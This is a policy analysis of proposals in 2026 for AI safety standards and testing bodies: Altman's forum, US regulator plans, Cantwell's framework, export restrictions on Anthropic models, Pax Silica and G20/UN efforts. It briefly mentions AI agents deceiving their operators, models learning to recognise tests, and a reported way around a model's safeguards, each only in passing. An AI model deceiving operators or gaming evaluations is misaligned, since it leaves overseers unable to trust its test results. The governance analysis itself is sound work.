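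### Altman's international forum

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others that would set standards and analyse risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying it would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He cites aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples.

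The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries accept inspections of all their nuclear material in return for access to the technology. Altman would offer a similar bargain, with access to frontier models as the reward. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that G7 leaders at Evian discussed a similar "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models.

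The reward lets Altman's forum enforce its rules without an international police force, but only on countries and companies that need somebody else's models. It does not work on OpenAI, which makes its own models.

The nuclear precedent has the same weakness. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the US, do not have to open all their sites, and the agency inspects only those they offer. An AI forum that worked this way would check the customers of frontier AI more closely than its makers. Altman wants the forum to "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", but he also told the leaders at Evian that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States", according to Axios. Both can be true only if American law requires OpenAI to follow the forum's rules, so his plan depends on something like Amodei's or Hassabis's.

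A further problem, according to SiliconANGLE, is that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, whereas inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and measure the uranium. Inspectors could perhaps count chips and check how much electricity a site uses, but they would also need access to the model to tell what it had learned.

Some critics want a more inclusive body. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall accepts that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but argues for a global agency that grows out of United Nations talks. On the day of the Evian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz.

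### Plans in Washington

In July, the Trump administration considered its own version of FINRA, an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which Wall Street and the AI companies would jointly help set safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and Trump hadn't yet seen it. The report doesn't specify which tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it.

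The SEC seems a poor choice to supervise the new regulator. It can correct FINRA because its staff understand brokerage at least as well as FINRA's do, but they know much less about biological weapons or deceptive AI agents, and might have to accept whatever the new regulator told them. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests frontier models, so it would be a more natural supervisor.

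Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers to build on the Commerce Department. Under her framework of 7 October, NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would continuously evaluate the models. Independent auditors would confirm that developers complied, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide suggested that national security specialists could test whether models help with biological weapons, while outside groups tested whether agents deceive their operators. That division is sensible. Cantwell hasn't settled the penalties.

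The framework is a set of principles, not a bill. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored S 3952, Republican senator Todd Young's bill to give NIST's AI centre a basis in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been working on a separate AI bill without her. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, wants "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws.

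Neither these proposals nor the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the next Congress to set AI safety standards and expects more attention to consumer protection when Democrats take the majority in January.

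### Five problems for any standards body

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that choosing an institutional form was never the hard part. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The paper lists five problems that plans based on FINRA leave open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The other designs have trouble with these problems too.

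On independence, they compare industry funding to the credit ratings that borrowers paid for before 2008. A board with a public majority helps, but they warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. For example, a professor might join as an independent expert and later take consulting work from a developer. Amodei's government agency avoids this problem but could come under political pressure, a risk he acknowledges by asking for protection against favouritism.

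Testing a frontier model might produce a working cyberattack that a foreign army would want, a national security problem that FINRA has never had when inspecting brokerages. A body that sees every developer's unreleased models would also be a major target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Hassabis's plan could accommodate these levels fairly easily because it involves the national laboratories. Altman's forum would need an extra level for details that allied governments may see, and its members would have to agree on which governments count as allies.

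The American plans look weakest on legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body act as the judge of international standards. They also think the public won't trust a body that ignores privacy, jobs and inequality. They are right about privacy, since testers can measure whether a model leaks personal data, but no pre-release test can show how many people employers will replace with the model.

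Testers currently need permission from each company, which grants it one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal wouldn't change that. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. Amodei and the FRONTIER Act propose compulsory testing, which would be stronger than a commitment of this kind.

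Access is little use without people who can run the tests, and most of them work for the developers. Hassabis would pay enough to attract them. Nguyen and colleagues would also train new testers through scholarships that require public service, and set conflict-of-interest rules so that testers don't use the job to get hired by a developer.

The last problem, measurement, makes a simple pass or fail hard to justify. Benchmarks become too easy, test reports often omit the uncertainty, and models change after testing. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and would label early results as provisional. Cantwell's continuous testing comes closest to this. But certifying processes isn't enough on its own, because somebody still has to test for the most dangerous abilities before release, even if the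 results are rough.

### Separating the rules, the tools and the tests

Their main proposal is to split the work among three sets of institutions with separate funding:

- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would get no industry money at all.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared testing software, is where industry's money would go. An engineering body like MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks for AI, could build it.
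- **Evaluations** would be the work of institutions that serve the public interest. RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, could pair up with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

This is better than the single body Hassabis proposed, which would write the tests, run them and get most of its budget from the companies it tests. Shared software would also help with a problem seen in the Singapore–Korea test, where two institutes each built their own software and got quite different results for the same model.

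The ban on industry money may be stricter than it needs to be, because companies couldn't threaten to withhold a levy fixed by law. If philanthropists or annual government budgets had to fund the specifications, the work might run short of money or come under pressure from those funders instead.

The split also has a drawback. Testers are the first to notice when a specification doesn't work, for example because models have learned to recognise the test. If they belong to a separate organisation, someone has to make sure their findings reach the people who can change the rules. Regular joint reviews, perhaps at the quarterly pace Hassabis suggests, would solve most of this problem.

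Brookings is more concerned with what happens after the tests. It urges the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Otherwise, it argues, companies would get common rules and governments would appear to act without holding anyone to account. This is a fair criticism of Hassabis's voluntary stage, which has no penalties and no fixed end.

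The Brookings plan is also the broadest. It proposes "behavioral standards" for how AI companies treat competitors, such as whether they give application developers access to their systems and to computing power. These concerns are real, but competition authorities should handle them instead of a safety body. Governments disagree about competition policy even more than about dangerous models, so adding it to the agenda would delay the tests that nearly everybody wants.

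### How would other governments take part?

Most of the proposed designs are American and meant for American companies, with other countries expected to follow later. The table shows what each design leaves undecided.

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who enforces | Who pays | How a foreign government takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, only models that pass may enter the US market | Mostly industry | No formal role; the US framework would be a starting point for shared standards |
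| Amodei, June essay | Left open | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises | The US government, which can block a model | Left open | Joins a coalition with compatible standards and keeps its own authority |
| Altman | The forum | Left open | The forum, through access to models | Left open | Joins, follows the rules and gets access |
| Treasury-backed plan | The regulator, with the AI and finance industries | Left open | Left open, under the SEC | Left open | No role reported |
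| Cantwell | NIST | Government and outside testers | Left open, possibly with civil or criminal penalties | Left open | No specific role reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An institution without industry money | Public-interest institutions | Left open | Neutral funders for specifications, industry for infrastructure | Has a reserved seat |
| Brookings | Companies, governments and civil society | Left open | Governments | Left open | Helps to oversee the whole process |

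A reserved seat may give its holder little influence. Suppose the body has a board of 15, and Britain, Japan and the EU each get one seat. Their representatives would see drafts early and could argue for a stricter test, but the other members could outvote them 12 to three. The three might then find it harder to criticise the test at home, because they helped write it.

The right to check results would be more useful. If the American body gave partner institutes its logs and access to the model, Britain's AI Security Institute could rerun a random sample of the tasks and decide for itself how much risk to accept. Britain would then rely on the board's test data, which it could verify, rather than on the board's independence. Amodei's coalition comes closest to this arrangement, because each country keeps full authority over its own affairs while regulators work to compatible standards.

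Any of these bodies would also need a link to the formal standards system, because a forum open only to selected democracies wouldn't count as international under WTO rules. It could publish its test methods and offer them to ISO, as Britain did when it offered its security code to ETSI. Governments could keep the thresholds and the secret test questions.

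## What divides the governments that would have to agree?

Governments argue less about how to test AI than about who can use the strongest models and who writes the rules. In 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two American models for nearly three weeks, and reportedly asked developers not to give British testers new models before release. The US also objects to Europe's AI law. China is setting up an international AI organisation that no Western country has joined.

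Even close friends would find some agreements hard to reach and others hard to keep. These problems need different solutions.

### Agreeing on a format, and agreeing on a limit

Suppose Britain and Japan both want developers to report test results in a single format, but each has already designed its own. The table gives invented figures for each government's yearly benefit, with Britain's first.

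| | Japan uses the Japanese format | Japan uses the British format |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain uses the British format** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Britain uses the Japanese format** | 0 + 2 = 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Once both countries use the British format, Japan has no reason to go back to its own, because its benefit would fall from 2 to 1, so nobody has to police the agreement. But the agreement is hard to reach because each government would like the other to switch. Political scientists call this a coordination problem.

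Suppose the two governments are considering a strict limit on how much a model may help someone planning a biological attack. The limit would make both countries safer, but it would delay products and send some investment to whichever country was laxer.

| | Japan is strict | Japan is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Britain is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Britain and Japan each gain a point by being lax, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and a promise alone won't solve it. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be more than 2 points to outweigh the point gained by cheating. If they catch only a fifth, it must be more than 5.

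Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised scholars for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation, when coordination problems work differently. Telecommunications standards became a common example of coordination. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) found that governments in that field mostly disagreed about which agreement to choose, and the more powerful ones tended to get their way. If AI follows the same pattern, the common test format will probably be close to the one the United States prefers.

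An agreement that is easy to keep can still be slow to reach. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that governments bargain harder when they expect to live with the result for a long time. Suppose a format in the first table lasts ten years. Japan gets 20 points if it accepts the British format at once, but 24 if it refuses for three years and Britain then gives in. If a format lasts only two years, Japan gains nothing by refusing for the first year. AI tests go out of date quickly, so governments should have less reason to fight over them, unless they expect the first format to shape all the later ones.

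Test formats mostly belong in the first table and costly safety thresholds in the second. But a government that greatly fears an attack at home may choose a strict threshold whatever its neighbours do. A dispute about format can also really be about the threshold, because the number of attempts a test allows can determine whether a model passes.

### Who gets the strongest models?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official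 confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and without details, foreign customers couldn't judge who was right.

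Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, alongside the US government and private testers. That work didn't protect British users' access when the US government changed its position. Countries could agree fully on how to test a model and still lose access to it.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department dropped its export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A foreign regulator would find it very hard to test for that and might not want to. The department can restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

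The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said officials were managing the release of advanced models carefully so that partner countries didn't get attacked. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws could help criminals attack a hospital in Seoul as easily as one in Chicago. But that is a reason to restrict dangerous uses everywhere, and it doesn't explain why nationality should decide who can use the model.

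The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed that decision. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal became public on 11 October. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented, so the account depends on the Telegraph alone.

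If the report is right, Britain got its early access back, but Washington could make the same request again without changing any law. That would be a serious weakness in a recognition agreement, because a partner institute can't rerun a sample of American tests without access to the model.

### Trade, sovereignty and Pax Silica

Since Vice President JD Vance's speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, the Trump administration has criticised the EU for putting safety ahead of innovation. In reply, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters in July 2026 that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", although the EU was asking for access to Mythos at the time.

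Neither payoff table quite fits this dispute. In the coordination problem, Japan would still rather use the British format than have no common format. If it disliked the British format so much that its benefit fell from 2 to 0, it would do better to keep its own, and Britain couldn't persuade it to switch by waiting. American officials seem to dislike much of the AI Act that strongly. They may feel differently about a shared test for cyberattacks, which serves their own security policy.

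The June restrictions also strengthened the case for European independence. Bitter finds that the other G7 members now see dependence on the United States as a liability, and lists programmes such as the EU's InvestAI as part of a response worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Europe would take longer to replace American models than that total suggests, because some of the programmes have other purposes, such as France's PROQCIMA, which is for quantum computers.

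For now, most European governments want both independence and American technology. On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, the EU signed the declaration behind Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, and notes that the Commission had just adopted a package of measures on that subject.

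The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The declaration isn't binding, and the June order showed that such a promise guarantees little when the US government sees a security risk. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July discussion in which policy specialists noted that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models.

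In November the United States, India and eight other countries went a little further and agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared task, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. They also promised to do more to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, and plan to set up working groups, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow.

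The Pax Silica working groups could usefully write a common standard for protecting model weights from theft, although Pax Silica itself is not a standards agreement and its first practical project concerns cargo passing through Panama. Every member has a reason to want such a standard, and it might also make the US government more willing to let partners hold advanced models.

Membership is a problem even in Pax Silica. Seven of the eight likely partners had joined by the end of June, but Canada had not, although it was the only one of the eight to join all four of the AI agreements compared earlier. A keen partner on safety can evidently still be left out of an initiative on supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but records complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits.

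### A small group or a wide one?

Supporters of a small group argue that countries with similar laws can agree faster and trust each other with more. The paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates such a group and two wider ones on responsiveness (how quickly the group could write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether the people affected would accept them) and technical expertise.

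| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that would suit the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods and management processes |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
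| All the countries on ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, and technical standards that let systems work together |

These ratings are judgements. The paper describes the Seoul signatories as reasonably aligned, which is harder to defend now that the United States has cut the others off from its models. Its high rating for their expertise is better supported, because the safety institutes have run joint tests and published guidance together.

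The paper's most debatable choice is to leave safety thresholds to the small group. Its members could probably agree on a threshold more easily than the whole world. But if the threshold is costly to meet, a country outside the group can gain by being laxer, as in the second payoff table. A strict limit would bind the members but not Chinese developers.

They could reduce that advantage by applying the limit to every model sold in their markets, so a Chinese company that wanted European customers would have to meet the European limit. This wouldn't work well for open models, which anybody can download and run, or for models that a company or army uses only in its own country.

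The main argument for including China is that it builds strong models. China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites a forecast that Chinese AI investment would reach $98 billion in 2025, and puts American private investment at $110 billion. The American figure leaves out public money, so the two aren't directly comparable, but no other country comes close to either.

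People whose governments have joined an American-led group also use Chinese models. Tanner and colleagues report that several companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. A rule that did not cover these models would leave out some of the AI that citizens of the member countries use.

Some signs suggest that agreement with China is possible. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. Specialists at the July discussion noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole. The specialists disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing much stronger evidence.

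Even so, governments that agree on a list of dangers may still not agree to inspect models together. American officials suspect China of trying to make international organisations serve its own interests, and China has good reason to distrust a group that the United States organised partly to contain it. Neither would want to show the other its secret test questions on biological weapons or the flaws its models had found in important software. They could more easily agree on how to report an accident, because a common reporting form wouldn't require either side to hand over a model.

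### Britain's attempt to bring in both

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global agreement on AI, and presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it covers nearly all frontier developers, but it is much smaller than the UN.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead efforts to prevent a loss of control over AI but needs the support of both the US and China. That seems right, because the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a text.

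The United States may be the harder one to persuade. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). China has been asking for a new organisation. Britain could avoid this dispute by giving the work to existing bodies. The OECD, for example, already collects reports from developers and could add a common incident form.

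Independent safety checks would be harder to agree on because someone has to choose the inspectors. A Chinese developer might refuse an American inspector, and an American developer is just as likely to refuse a Chinese one. Each country could appoint its own inspectors under a common method, as aviation regulators do, but other countries would then need a way to check their work.

### The UN, China and the countries that import AI

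The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its main strength is that it is open to all 193 member states, so none can complain of being left out. But the UN designed it for discussion, so governments can't use it to negotiate rules. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, and its mandate currently covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

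Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, accept that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN has the legitimacy to bring everyone together. They note that 118 countries are outside the existing international initiatives on AI. They want the UN to develop a minimum documentation standard and templates for mutual recognition. Templates are a good project for a slow, inclusive body like the UN, because a small regulator could copy one without accepting anyone else's threshold, and two countries that trusted each other could use it immediately.

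In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few computers or specialists may see a strict safety standard as a luxury, or as a way for rich countries to keep their lead.

China has appealed to this concern. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials promise to help members build their own AI. The specialists quoted by Tanner and colleagues saw few African members and no clear commitments, and thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

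Another Chinese initiative may matter more for standards. At a UN summit the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If many countries adopted Chinese tests while the G7 and its partners used their own, developers would face two testing systems. Chan and Alden warn that such rival regimes could split standards and disrupt the AI supply chain.

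Countries that import AI would suffer most from such a split. A health ministry might be choosing between an American model, whose report gives a success rate of 20%, and a cheaper Chinese one, whose report gives 89%. The two models could be equally good if the American testers allowed one attempt per task and the Chinese testers allowed ten. The ministry needs a common reporting format much more than a common pass mark.

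Importers also want a say in decisions about access. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". India and many poorer countries judge AI governance largely by who gets frontier models and on what conditions, according to GCSP. Altman's plan would give them access in return for following the rules of an American-led forum. Many would probably accept, but a country that signs because it needs the models may not agree with the rules, and may stop following them when a good Chinese alternative appears.

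### What better design could settle

The dispute over formats is the easiest to settle through the design of an agreement. Governments could divide the choice of formats by type of test, using Britain's for cyberattack tests and Japan's for tests in several languages, so that each got its way on something. Having these choices expire after two years would lower the stakes further.

An agreement could also protect testers' access by letting partner institutes keep testing a model even when its home government had restricted it for everyone else. It could require written reasons for a restriction and, except in an emergency, two weeks' notice. Under these terms, Britain's institute could have examined Fable in June and advised its own ministers on the danger. But the United States would still decide what counted as an emergency, and it might refuse to sign anything that limited its national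 security powers.

Different tasks can have different members. Medical device regulators already work this way. China belongs to the forum that writes common guidance, but not to the five-country programme that shares audits. In AI, a wide group could agree on vocabulary and incident reports, while a smaller group of institutes that trust each other could exchange secret tests. China might object to its exclusion from the smaller group, but it would help write the standards it was most likely to use.

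Careful drafting cannot settle how much risk people should accept, or overcome American officials' dislike of the AI Act. Strict thresholds that cover both the US and China would also need inspections, which neither government has agreed to. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Bank supervisors set up the Basel Committee after a bank failed, but took another 13 years to agree on capital rules. Governments that expect a crisis to change minds should work out the inspection methods beforehand.
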